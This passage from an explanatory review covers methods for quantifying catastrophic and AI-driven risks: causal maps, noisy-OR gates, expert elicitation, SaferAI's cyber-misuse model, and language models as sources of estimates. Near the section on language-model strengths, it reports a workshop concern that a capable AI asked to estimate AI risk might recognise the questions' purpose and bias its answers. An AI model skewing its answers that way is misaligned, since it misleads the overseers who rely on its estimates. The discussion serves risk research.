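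The formula remains correct when the layers affect one another, provided that g and e are conditional probabilities. But the recommendation to work on one layer at a time assumes that doing so does not affect the others, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they did not model such interactions. They give the example of a travel restriction that slows both a pandemic and research on a treatment. They also discuss risk factors, such as bad global governance, that could weaken several layers at once without directly causing extinction.

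A single chain of stages can also miss routes that skip a stage. In 2020, the research group Convergence Analysis published causal diagrams that start with a chain for dangerous technology: people develop hazardous information, it spreads, someone uses it, a harmful event follows, civilisation collapses, and the collapse becomes an existential catastrophe. The diagrams then add three routes that skip stages. The developers may use the information themselves without it spreading. An accident during the research may cause the harm before anyone uses the result on purpose. A harmful event may also cause extinction without a collapse first.

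The bypasses can easily carry more risk than the main chain. Suppose researchers have designed a dangerous pathogen, the design has a 50% chance of spreading to others, and if it spreads, there is a 4% chance that someone uses it. The main chain gives a 2% risk. If there is also a 1% chance that the researchers' own government uses it and a 3% chance that it escapes from the laboratory, the total is nearly 6%. An analyst who drew only the main chain would miss two thirds of the risk and overrate secrecy, which does not reduce the risk from the other two routes.

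In the full diagram, the routes from natural events and other risky human actions join the technological route at the point where harm begins. The diagram links each intervention to the steps it affects. Before harm begins, different dangers need different kinds of prevention. Laboratory safety, for example, won't stop an asteroid. Afterwards the dangers look more alike, so a refuge or a seed bank could help with many of them. Convergence Analysis did not design the diagrams to give numbers or represent feedback, and they fit fast disasters better than slow ones such as global warming.

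### Outcomes without a catastrophe

Nearly all of these maps assume that the worst outcomes begin with a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 analysis of how AI could fail, object that this leaves out part of the probability. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer realistically take them back. By their definition, this would be an existential outcome, even though nobody would have died and the economy might be thriving. ASI-PATH has no node for this outcome, and the Convergence diagrams were not designed for it.

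Their remedy is a split into exclusive cases:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome | catastrophe) + P(existential outcome and no catastrophe)

If a civilisation-scale catastrophe has a 10% chance and one in ten such catastrophes would be existential, the first term is 1%. If the gradual route has a 2% chance, the total is 3%. An analyst who stops after the first term assumes that the second is zero, and ought to defend that assumption. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either term. They stress that delegation alone isn't enough, so anyone who puts a large number on the second term must explain why people could never reverse the arrangement.

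In discussing the first term, they warn that a successful policy can make one of the layers look worse, which is true of any split by stage. Of the 10% chance of catastrophe, nine percentage points are for recoverable catastrophes and one is for unrecoverable ones. Suppose a policy prevents two thirds of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the unrecoverable ones. The recoverable part falls to 3% and the unrecoverable part to 0.5%, so the existential risk through catastrophe halves. But the chance of recovering from a catastrophe, if one happens, drops from 90% to 86%, because the policy prevented a larger share of the recoverable ones. Someone who judged the policy by that conditional probability alone would conclude that it had done harm.

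## How are the strengths of the links estimated?

After drawing the map, the analyst has to assign numbers, most of which go into the conditional probability tables. Suppose the node is a halt in the world's food trade and its parents are a regional nuclear war and a severe pandemic. The table gives the probability of a halt in four cases: neither parent happens, only the war, only the pandemic, or both. Military experts can say something about the war and epidemiologists about the pandemic, but the last probability is hard to estimate because hardly anyone has studied the two together and nobody can calculate it from the other three.

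As a node gains parents, interactions between them soon account for most of the rows in its probability table. Each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows, so a yes-or-no node with n such parents needs 2^n probabilities. That is 8 probabilities for three parents, 32 for five, and 1,024 for ten. Of those 1,024 rows, one describes a world with none of the ten causes, ten describe a single cause acting alone, and the other 1,013 describe interactions. At two minutes a row, an expert would need about 34 hours to fill in the table.

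Analysts therefore replace large tables with formulas that need only a few numbers. Each formula saves work by relying on an assumption about how causes combine, and that assumption can be wrong.

### Gates

The AND and OR gates of a fault tree set every conditional probability to zero or one, so the analyst has no link strengths to estimate. An OR gate is right for definitions, since a nuclear war between India and Pakistan is always a nuclear war. It is usually wrong for causes, because a war doesn't always stop trade, and other events can stop it too.

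Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add a CHOICE gate for attackers who can try only one of several routes. In their example, a data thief can hide the transfer in network traffic or have an insider carry the data out on a USB stick, but doing both would risk exposure. If the two routes work 50% and 30% of the time, an attacker who can try both independently succeeds 65% of the time. An attacker who has to choose succeeds 50% of the time by always picking the better route, and 40% of the time by picking at random.

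### Noisy-OR

A noisy-OR gate allows causes to fail. Each cause has a strength, which is the probability that it brings about the effect by itself. The gate also has a leak, the probability that the effect happens when none of the listed causes does. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails and nothing off the list produces it, so

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

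with one factor for each cause that is present. If war has a strength of 0.3, the pandemic has a strength of 0.2 and the leak is 0.01, the formula fills in the whole table:

| War | Pandemic | Probability that food trade halts |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.307 |
| No | Yes | 1 − 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.208 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.446 |

Three numbers have replaced four, which is no great saving, but with ten parents eleven numbers replace 1,024.

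Analysts can easily ask experts for the wrong number. The strength of war excludes other causes of a halt in trade, but an expert asked "How likely is a halt if there is a war but no pandemic?" will include them. If the leak, which is the probability that these other causes stop trade, is 1%, the difference is trivial, because a strength of 30% gives a 30.7% probability of a halt. If the leak is 20%, an answer of 30% implies a strength of only 12.5%, since 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.30. An analyst who enters 30% as the strength will then get a 44% probability of a halt when there is a war but no pandemic.

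The formula also assumes that whatever stops one cause from working is independent of whatever stops the others. Perhaps trade would survive a war only if the exporting countries held large grain reserves, and the same reserves would carry it through a pandemic. The two causes would then tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where the pandemic stops trade only in circumstances where the war would too, the value in the bottom row is 0.307 instead of 0.446.

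The leak matters most when the listed causes are unlikely. If the war and the pandemic are independent and each has a 5% chance, the probability of a halt is about 3.5% with the leak and 2.5% without it, so causes missing from the map account for over a quarter of the total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a leak normally covers such causes, but they set it to zero for simplicity and don't claim to have included every path. For that reason alone, their totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

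### Factors that are worse together

A noisy-OR gate cannot represent synergy between causes. Whatever the link strengths, the probability it gives for the effect when two causes are present is never more than the sum of the probabilities with each cause alone. For some combinations of causes, the true probability is much higher than that sum.

Suppose an expert is estimating the probability that a newly discovered pathogen will kill a tenth of humanity. If it spreads very easily but is rarely fatal, the expert might say 2%, since it could still mutate. If it kills most of those it infects but spreads poorly, the expert might also say 2%. If it has both properties, the expert might say 40%. A noisy-OR gate with two strengths of 0.02 gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%, a tenth of the expert's figure.

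The simplest remedy is to fill in the table by hand, and with two or three parents there is little reason to do anything else. With more parents, the analyst can add a node for "spreads easily and is highly lethal", which is true exactly when both properties are present, and treat it as a further cause with its own strength. A strength of 0.375 gives the right answer here, because 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.625 = 0.40. Ten parents with one such pair need 12 numbers. The analyst can show experts the list of all 45 possible pairs, ask which would be much worse together than apart, and estimate only those. Triples can matter too, but there are 120 of them, which is too many for experts to review.

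Adding a cause to a noisy-OR gate never lowers the probability of the effect, so the gate can't represent a protective factor such as an effective vaccine. If the vaccine would reliably prevent the disaster, the analyst can replace it with "no effective vaccine within a year" and join that to the outbreak with an AND gate. If the vaccine would only make the disaster less likely, the analyst needs two strengths for the link from the outbreak to the disaster, one with the vaccine and one without.

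### Ranked nodes

Many factors come in degrees, such as the quality of disease surveillance or the tension between two governments. If a node and its three parents each have five levels, from very low to very high, the node's table has 125 rows with four free probabilities each, or 500 numbers.

Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and a colleague proposed ranked nodes for Bayesian networks in 2007. A ranked node has ordered levels, such as five running from "very low" to "very high". Each of the five takes up a fifth of a scale from 0 to 1, so the midpoint of "very low" is 0.1 and that of "high" is 0.7. A child node's value follows a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1 and centred on a weighted average of its parents' values. For a child with three parents, the expert supplies three weights and one number for the spread of the curve.

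Suppose a country's readiness for a pandemic depends on surveillance, which is high (0.7), and vaccine production, which is very low (0.1). If vaccine production has twice the weight, the distribution for readiness is centred on (0.7 + 2 × 0.1) / 3 = 0.3, the middle of "low". With a standard deviation of 0.1, readiness has about a 68% chance of being low, and a 16% chance each of being very low or being medium or better.

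A weighted average lets strength in one factor make up for weakness in another. That may be wrong here, since good surveillance is not much use to a country that can't make a vaccine. An analyst who thinks the weakest factor limits the outcome can use the minimum of the parents' values instead, which moves the centre to 0.1. The choice between average and minimum can matter more than any of the weights. Ratings such as "high" also need definitions, because two experts who agree that surveillance is "high" may have quite different countries in mind.

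### Cross-impact analysis

Unlike these formulas, which all start from a finished diagram, cross-impact analysis starts from a list of events and is used to estimate how each would change the chances of the others. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised it in 1966 for a forecasting game they designed for Kaiser Aluminum. In surveys of the time, respondents estimated the probability of each future event separately, as if none affected the rest.

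The events label both the rows and the columns of a matrix, and each cell holds the probability of the column's event given that the row's event has happened. Ten events need ten starting probabilities and 90 cells, far fewer than the 1,023 numbers of a full joint distribution, because the matrix covers only pairs. The early computer version picked an event at random, used a random draw to decide whether it happened, adjusted the probabilities of the remaining events, and went on to the next. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened became its revised probability.

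Some of the numbers in the matrix can be calculated from the others, which helps catch mistakes. Suppose an expert gives war a 10% chance, a halt in food trade a 20% chance, and a halt given war a 60% chance. Both events together then have a 6% chance, so the probability of war given a halt must be 6/20, or 30%. If the expert instead estimated it at 45%, at least one of the four estimates has to change. An estimate above 50% would be impossible whatever the probability of a halt given war, because war and a halt together can't be more likely than war alone.

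The same three numbers determine the probability of a halt if there is no war, which is (0.20 − 0.06) / 0.90, or 15.6%. The analyst can ask the expert whether this figure sounds right. A careless simulation might raise the chance of a halt to 60% when war happens but leave it at 20% when war does not. The overall chance of a halt would then be 24% instead of the expert's 20%, because the expert's figure already allowed for the possibility of war and the simulation counted it again.

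Checking forecasts in pairs can miss inconsistencies among three or more. For example, an expert might give each of three countries a 50% chance of being the first to build some weapon, and say correctly that no two of them can both be first. Any two of these forecasts are consistent with each other, but the three add up to 150%. Later versions of the method dealt with this by using a computer to search for a full set of joint probabilities as close as possible to what the experts said.

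### Structured expert judgement

All of these methods need numbers from people, and elicitation is the structured procedure for getting them. The RAND Corporation developed one of the oldest procedures, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. In an early study, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The highest first answer was a hundred times the lowest, and the gap narrowed sharply over five questionnaires. But nobody could check the final answer, so the growing agreement doesn't show that it was accurate.

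Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead tests the experts and weights their answers by the results. Besides the real questions, they answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each one, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. Someone who misses 12 times gets practically no weight, and someone whose ranges are accurate but very wide gets less than someone whose ranges are accurate and narrow. The weights can change an estimate a lot. If one expert gives a link a probability of 2% and another gives it 30%, the simple average is 16%, but with weights of 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second it is 7.6%.

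In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the model on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights with some of the calibration questions and tested the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that combines accuracy and informativeness. The performance-weighted forecasts scored higher because their ranges were narrower, which made them about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, though they were somewhat less well calibrated.

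This is decent evidence that weighting helps with questions similar to the calibration questions. For a map of catastrophe, weighting may help with the lower layers. An analyst can test a nuclear expert on how many false alarms a warning system produced in a given year, but not on how often limited nuclear wars become unlimited ones.

The IDEA protocol combines parts of both traditions. Its letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values. Letting experts choose the confidence level is meant to reduce the overconfidence that appears when an analyst asks for a 90% range. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and make a second, private estimate.

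### A six-step method for AI misuse

Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, combine several of these methods to estimate how much AI adds to a risk. Their main application is cybercrime, where they measure harm as money lost per year, but they also intend the approach for biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

They begin by choosing scenarios, each made up of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists for cybersecurity give 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is plausible and representative. The second step breaks each scenario into four factors:

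annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

If 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $500,000 in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. The probability of success can be broken down further into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code. These steps form an AND gate, and experts estimate the probability of each step for attackers who have completed the one before it.

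The third step is to estimate a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The team bases it on incident reports, case studies and published statistics, and an outside expert reviews each model. To test whether reviewers pay attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which suggests that reviewers catch gross errors, though the test covered only one expert in one field. Loss of control has no such baseline, because it can't happen without AI.

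In the fourth step, the team picks indicators of what AI can do, at present mostly benchmarks, and ranks the tasks in each by difficulty. In the fifth, experts connect these to the risk by estimating each factor for criminals who have full access to an AI that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty but nothing harder. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. The team can apply the resulting curve to a new AI system as soon as its benchmark score is known, without consulting the experts again.

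*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a study using the IDEA protocol, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, had ten factors at five levels, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, give a range and reasons for each, and then do a second round. The team skipped factors whose baseline probability was already at least 85%, since AI could hardly raise them. The process still takes weeks or months, so the team used it in full for only one of the nine scenarios.

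The last step turns the experts' ranges into curves and combines them by simulation. For probabilities, the team fits Beta distributions, a family of curves that stay between 0 and 1 and can lean heavily to either side. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks there are most likely 60 attackers but could be anywhere from 20 to 400, the mean is 110, nearly twice the best guess. Multiplying best guesses together would therefore understate the expected damage. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, chosen at random with equal probability, so no run mixes different experts' assumptions.

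The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, which can't exceed one, and they disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. No single factor explained the increase in all seven. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, and hope that publishing them will let other experts say which ones they dispute.

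### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds at which they would add safeguards or hold back a model, often in terms such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such words with a Bayesian network. An analyst breaks the threshold into variables, gives each a few defined states, draws the links between them, and calculates the probability that the threshold has been crossed. In the paper's phishing example, the growth in AI-enabled attacks is a variable with four states, and it may depend on the availability of AI tools and on how well current filters work.

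Jackson and colleagues propose a way to combine expert opinion with data. An expert's estimate counts as a certain number of past observations, to which real observations are then added. If an expert thinks that 20% of attacks of some kind succeed, and this opinion has the weight of ten observations, it counts as two successes in ten. If six of the next ten attacks succeed, the new estimate is 8/20, or 40%. With a weight of 90 observations, the estimate would rise only to 24%. They suggest setting the weight by the expert's own confidence. Cooke's work is a reason to be wary of that, since confident experts may be badly calibrated. A weight based on past performance would be safer where one is available.

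They don't think agreement among experts is enough to validate a network. The tests they suggest include whether the network's structure matches known patterns of attack, whether it leaves out important variables, whether its results agree with other measures of risk, and whether it would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. The last test is the most demanding and the least available for catastrophes.

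A scenario model is easier to fill in, because each expert can picture one particular attack, but it covers only a slice of the risk. A network can include defences and shared causes, but its tables grow exponentially. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint workshop that the two teams held in 2026 with 22 experts. Some participants doubted that more detail was worth having while the data were so poor, since it could make a result look accurate when it depended on guesses. This concern favours simple formulas such as noisy-OR, even where the full table would be more faithful.

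### Language models as a source of links

Experts are scarce and slow, so researchers have started asking language models to draw the maps and estimate the strengths of the links. They usually test a model by hiding the links or numbers in a published Bayesian network and seeing how well the model recovers them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o3 the name, description and distribution of each variable, but no data, and asked for the whole set of links at once. They counted one error for each link they would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true network. On Asia, an eight-node textbook network about lung disease, o3 made no errors. It averaged 35.6 errors on a 27-node network about car insurance and 41.8 on a 37-node network for monitoring patients.

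The true insurance network has 52 links and the true patient network has 46, so someone who drew no links would have made 52 and 46 errors. On these larger networks, o3 did only somewhat better than that. Standard statistical algorithms with 100 data points did worse than o3, making 51 to 72 errors on the insurance network and 46 to 50 on the patient network. The larger networks are the relevant comparison because maps of catastrophe often have dozens of nodes and no data.

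Results on the small networks may also overstate how well the models perform. These networks are famous teaching examples, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that such networks are probably in the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that their gains came from reasoning instead of memory. In the 2026 experiments, a language model working alone found most of the true links in several public networks but also drew many false ones. The false links are tolerable in a first draft, since an expert can remove a wrong link more easily than think of a missing one.

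A second model can check the first, but its agreement is weak evidence, because two models trained on much the same text can easily make the same mistake. Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, used GPT-4o and Claude on a dataset about sleep and health, with one model proposing links and the other criticising them. The second model confirmed 10 of the 12 links. It was perhaps more useful for suggesting factors that weren't in the data, such as depression and income, which might affect several of the variables that were. Shaposhnyk and colleagues also found pairs that seemed to influence each other, such as stress and sleep, and had to pick one direction for each pair to avoid a loop.

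### Language models as a source of strengths

The largest test of link strengths covers 80 published networks in fields from medicine to finance. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave several language models the correct links and asked them to fill in the conditional probability tables. The non-reasoning models came closer to the published numbers than a table of equal probabilities, which is what someone who knew nothing would use. They stayed ahead of the baselines for nodes with up to five parents. When the researchers scrambled the variable names, the models did worse than equal probabilities, so they had been using the names' meanings.

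Asking a model about each state separately usually worked better than asking for a whole row at once. Using the probability a model assigned to the next word, instead of asking it for a number, gave worse estimates than random guessing. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than ordinary models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model when the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and the worst when they were not, which is a sign of overconfidence.

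Beating equal probabilities is a weak test. Nafar and colleagues recommend using the language model's estimates as a starting point and combining them with data, with the same kind of weighting that Jackson and colleagues use. With three data points, the mixture beat both the language model alone and 30 data points alone. It still helped with 1,000 data points, because some combinations of parents are so rare that even a large sample contains no example of them. With 10,000, the data alone were best. The top layers of a map of catastrophe have no data points, so the analyst has only the language model's estimates, which are the weakest version of the method.

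Newer models are not clearly more reliable. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (*Linear-LLM-SCM*, 2026) tested four language models, including GPT-5.4, on seven real networks of continuous variables. The strength of a link in these networks is how much the child changes when the parent increases by one unit. They ran each test 25 times on the setting that should make answers most repeatable, but the three larger models still gave different strengths from run to run. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was more consistent but less accurate.

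The researchers also added false links to a network about household spending. Three of the four models' estimates moved further from the truth in all four altered versions. GPT-5.4's estimates moved closer by the same measure, but this isn't reassuring, because a false link contains no information that could improve them. An analyst who draws a wrong arrow can't rely on a language model to give it a strength of zero.

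Language models also tend to allow less than people do for causes missing from the map. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models the same 11 questions that 48 students had answered about an effect with two possible causes. They then fitted a noisy-OR gate, with a leak representing unmentioned causes, to each set of answers. Most of the models behaved as if the stated causes were strong and the leak was small, whereas the students allowed more for unmentioned causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to treating the stated causes as certain to produce the effect and as the only causes.

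Most of the models, however, were more logical than the students in one respect. When the effect has happened, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely, and the students adjusted too little for this. The questions had no correct numerical answers, so the experiment can't show whose estimates of the leak were better. For maps of catastrophe, the students' caution looks better, because unlisted causes can make up much of the total. An analyst who takes strengths from a language model should ask it about the leak separately.

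The SaferAI team put the same questions to nine human experts and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five personas, each a cybersecurity specialist with a different background. The personas' probabilities were close to the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed more and were usually lower, as was their estimate of total risk. The gap widened at higher levels of AI capability, where the personas also gave narrower ranges than the humans did. Nobody knows which group was right, but the personas' agreement is a poor reason for narrow ranges because they all came from one model and so were not independent.

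At the 2026 workshop, some participants wanted to use language models to make the estimates because few experts know both AI and a field such as biology. In their report on the workshop, Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular when the risk comes from AI, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system whose danger is being estimated. A more capable system might recognise what the questions are for, and this might bias its answers. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out such estimates, but they want them overseen by human experts and checked against outside data.

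## What happens when factors move together or feed back on each other?

A map can give a badly wrong total even if every probability in it is accurate, because factors that share a cause tend to go wrong together. Suppose two safeguards stand between a false alarm and a nuclear launch. Officers check the warning, and the leader waits for confirmation. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail 1% of the time.

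High international tension makes both failures more likely, since officers are quicker to believe a warning and leaders are quicker to act on one. Say that tension is high 20% of the time, and that each safeguard then fails 42% of the time, against 2% when tension is low. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, because 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10. But the probability that both fail is

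P(both fail) = 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0353 + 0.0003 ≈ 3.6%

The leader fails to stop 10% of all alarms but 36% of those that get past the officers, because 84% of these come when tension is high. An analyst who assumed independence would multiply by 10% instead of the conditional probability, 36%, and so understate the danger by a factor of more than three.

The relative error from assuming independence grows as the analyst adds safeguards. If all failures were independent, a third safeguard of the same kind would cut the risk by 90%, from 1% to 0.1%. If tension affects all three, the third cuts the risk by only 58%, from 3.6% to 1.5%.

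If any single failure is enough to cause harm, the overlap lowers the risk instead, as it does with other alternative causes. The chance that at least one of the two safeguards fails is 19% if the failures are independent and 16.4% if they share tension as a cause. Catastrophes usually require several protections to fail, so assuming independence tends to underestimate their probability.

Quantities can also move together, in which case multiplying their averages can give the wrong result. The cybercrime model by Murray and colleagues multiplies the number of attackers by their chance of success. They acknowledge that it leaves out a likely connection, since more people would attack if success were more likely. Suppose 50 groups attack and 2% succeed in half of all years, while 150 groups attack and 6% succeed in the other half. The first kind of year has one success and the second has nine,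 so the average is five a year. Multiplying the average number of groups (100) by the average success rate (4%) gives only four.

A step that two routes share needs similar care. Thieves might have a 20% chance of breaking into a network and, once inside, two independent ways to get the data out, each with a 50% chance of working. Each complete route then has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one route works is 15%, which is the 20% chance of breaking in multiplied by the 75% chance that at least one way out works. Treating the routes as independent would give 19%, which is too high because both routes fail whenever the break-in fails. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the shared step once.

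### Adding the common cause

The usual remedy is to make tension a node in the map, with a link to each safeguard. With no special correction, the network then gives a 3.6% probability that both safeguards fail. If tension really does cause the failures, the network can also show what would help. Halving the time spent in high tension would lower the probability to 1.8%, while eliminating every failure in calm periods would lower it only to 3.5%.

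Including tension in the model raises the number of probabilities to estimate from two to five, and the added ones are harder to estimate. The historical record might show that each safeguard fails 10% of the time, but tense periods are rare, so it may not show how the failures divide between tense and calm periods. If tension is high 20% of the time, failure rates of 30% in tense periods and 5% in calm ones average to 10%, and both safeguards fail together 2% of the time. Rates of 50% and zero also average to 10%, but then both fail together 5% of the time. An analyst who knows only the overall failure rate and how often tension is high could therefore defend any probability of joint failure from 1% to 5%.

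Sometimes an analyst suspects that two factors move together but can't identify the cause. Murray and colleagues suggest a copula for such cases, which is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. For two yes-or-no events that each have probability p, it comes down to one extra number, such as their correlation ρ:

P(both) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

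A correlation of 0.284 reproduces the 3.6%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists failures that spread across several AI agents as a possible use for copulas. But policymakers can't act on a correlation, and an analyst who hears of a new crisis can't use the news to update the estimate, because the model has no node for crises. Murray and colleagues chose common parents over copulas to keep their own model simple.

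### How many dependences are worth modelling?

Any two factors might be related, and n factors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. In their September 2026 report on a workshop about AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat all the factors as independent, which they think is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware evade detection.

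Yet Jackson and colleagues don't recommend modelling every dependence, because each one needs new parameters, and these can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose. In the safeguards example, the analyst replaces a precise but wrong 1% with a range from 1% to 5%. The range reflects the uncertainty more honestly, but 45 adjustments of this kind could leave a total too vague to use. They see this as a reason to prefer models with few parameters.

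It is usually better to model a few common causes than to estimate a correlation for every pair of factors. Linking ten safeguards to a single tension node takes 11 more numbers than treating them as independent, one for tension and one for each safeguard. Estimating every pairwise correlation would take 45. It also helps to check how much dependence could matter before modelling it. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would both fail 1% of the time if they were independent, and at most 10% of the time however they are connected. If a government would make the same decision at 1% and at 10%, the analyst can leave the dependence out and say so.

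### Why a Bayesian network can't contain a loop

Tension and arms building affect each other, unlike a common cause, which affects several factors without being affected by them. Tension leads governments to build weapons, which alarm rival governments and raise tension further.

The arithmetic fails if an analyst draws arrows in both directions between tension and arms build-ups. Suppose the probability of high tension is 60% if governments are building up arms and 20% if they are not, and the probability of a build-up is 70% under high tension and 30% otherwise. In an acyclic network, the calculation starts from a node without parents, but here each node is the other's parent. Multiplying the two conditional probabilities for each of the four combinations gives 0.42, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.56. These add up to 1.16, so they can't be the probabilities of four mutually exclusive cases.

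The analyst's two tables contain four numbers, but three are enough to fix the joint probabilities of two yes-or-no events, so the four will usually be inconsistent. Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks*, show that the tables in a loop may fit no joint distribution, exactly one, or infinitely many. For example, if one table says that governments build arms exactly when tension is high, and the other says that tension is high exactly when they build arms, then any probability of high tension from 0% to 100% fits. If the second table instead says that tension is high exactly when they do not build arms, no joint distribution fits both tables.

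People remove loops by deleting the weaker arrow, reversing an arrow, or merging the nodes into a single node with four states. Baier and colleagues object that these fixes depend heavily on the application and can produce probabilities that disagree with the original tables. Merging is often good enough for someone who only wants a total, but the merged node doesn't show how an arms treaty would affect tension, which the reader may want to know.

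According to *A Structurally and Temporally Extended Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2013), simple networks have great difficulty representing feedback unless it has reached equilibrium. In its example, blood sugar raises insulin, which then lowers blood sugar. A healthy person's levels stay within a narrow range, so one set of probabilities can describe them. There is much less reason to think that an arms race has reached equilibrium.

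### Copies in time

The loop disappears once the analyst adds dates. Tension this year leads to arms building next year, which leads to tension the year after, so no arrow returns to its starting point. A dynamic Bayesian network does this by including a copy of every node for each period, called a time slice. *Bayesian Networks for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) explains that the arrows between slices run only forward, because later events can't affect earlier ones. The network therefore stays acyclic as long as each slice contains no loop of its own. Folding all the copies of a node back into one restores the original loop, as *Inferring Skin-Brain-Skin Connections from Infodemiology Data using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes.

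Suppose that each year's tension and arms building depend on the year before as follows:

| Situation this year | High tension next year | Arms build-up next year |
|---|---|---|
| High tension and a build-up | 90% | 90% |
| High tension only | 60% | 50% |
| Build-up only | 50% | 60% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

Today tension is high and nobody is building up arms. Next year, then, there is a 60% chance of high tension and a 50% chance of a build-up. If these are independent given today's situation, the chances of the four combinations, in the order of the table, are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Applying the table again gives the probability of high tension in the second year:

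0.30 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 57%

If a treaty ruled out any build-up, the figure would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%. The gap widens with time. In the long run, tension is high in 57% of years with the feedback and 20% without it, whatever the situation today. To get the probability of war by 2100, the analyst adds a war node to each slice and calculates the chance of at least one war.

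Tables that contradict each other in a static network can also become consistent when the network includes time. Suppose arms building follows tension, and tension follows the absence of arms, each with a delay of one year. A tense and unarmed world then becomes tense and armed, then calm and armed, then calm and unarmed, then tense and unarmed again. Baier and colleagues show that the probabilities in such a case may never settle, but that their long-run average always exists. In this example, tension is high in half of all years.

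A dynamic network needs many more estimates than a static one. The table above has eight probabilities, while a static network with a single arrow from tension to arms needs three. Those eight are enough for any number of years if the same rules always apply, but few people would expect the rules for 2027 to hold in 2090, and each new set of rules needs eight more probabilities.

The analyst must also choose the length of each time step. *Gene regulatory network inference* (2018) warns that a dynamic network forces every process onto essentially the same timescale, which can be a serious limitation. Arms buildups take years, but a leader has minutes to judge a missile warning. A network with yearly steps can't show a crisis unfolding, and one with one-minute steps would need over half a million steps per year. Continuous-time models avoid this problem, but their mathematics is harder.

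The order of events can also be uncertain. Baier and colleagues give the example of one study that measures how many people with a fever have Covid-19 and another that measures how many people with Covid-19 have a fever. If the studies didn't record whether the fever or Covid-19 came first, an analyst who imposes an order may get spurious results.

Murray and colleagues considered models with explicit dynamics but chose a static network because their forecasts covered only one year and they had little data. A static network is reasonable for one year, since feedback has little time to build up, but much less reasonable for a forecast to 2100.

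### Causal loop diagrams

A causal loop diagram can show feedback loops, but it doesn't include probabilities. An arrow has a plus sign if a rise in one quantity pushes the other up, and a minus sign if it pushes the other down. Both arrows between tension and arms building have plus signs, so they form a reinforcing loop, in which a rise in either quantity leads to a further rise in that same quantity. If tension also prompts diplomacy, and diplomacy lowers tension, those two form a balancing loop. In general, a loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs.

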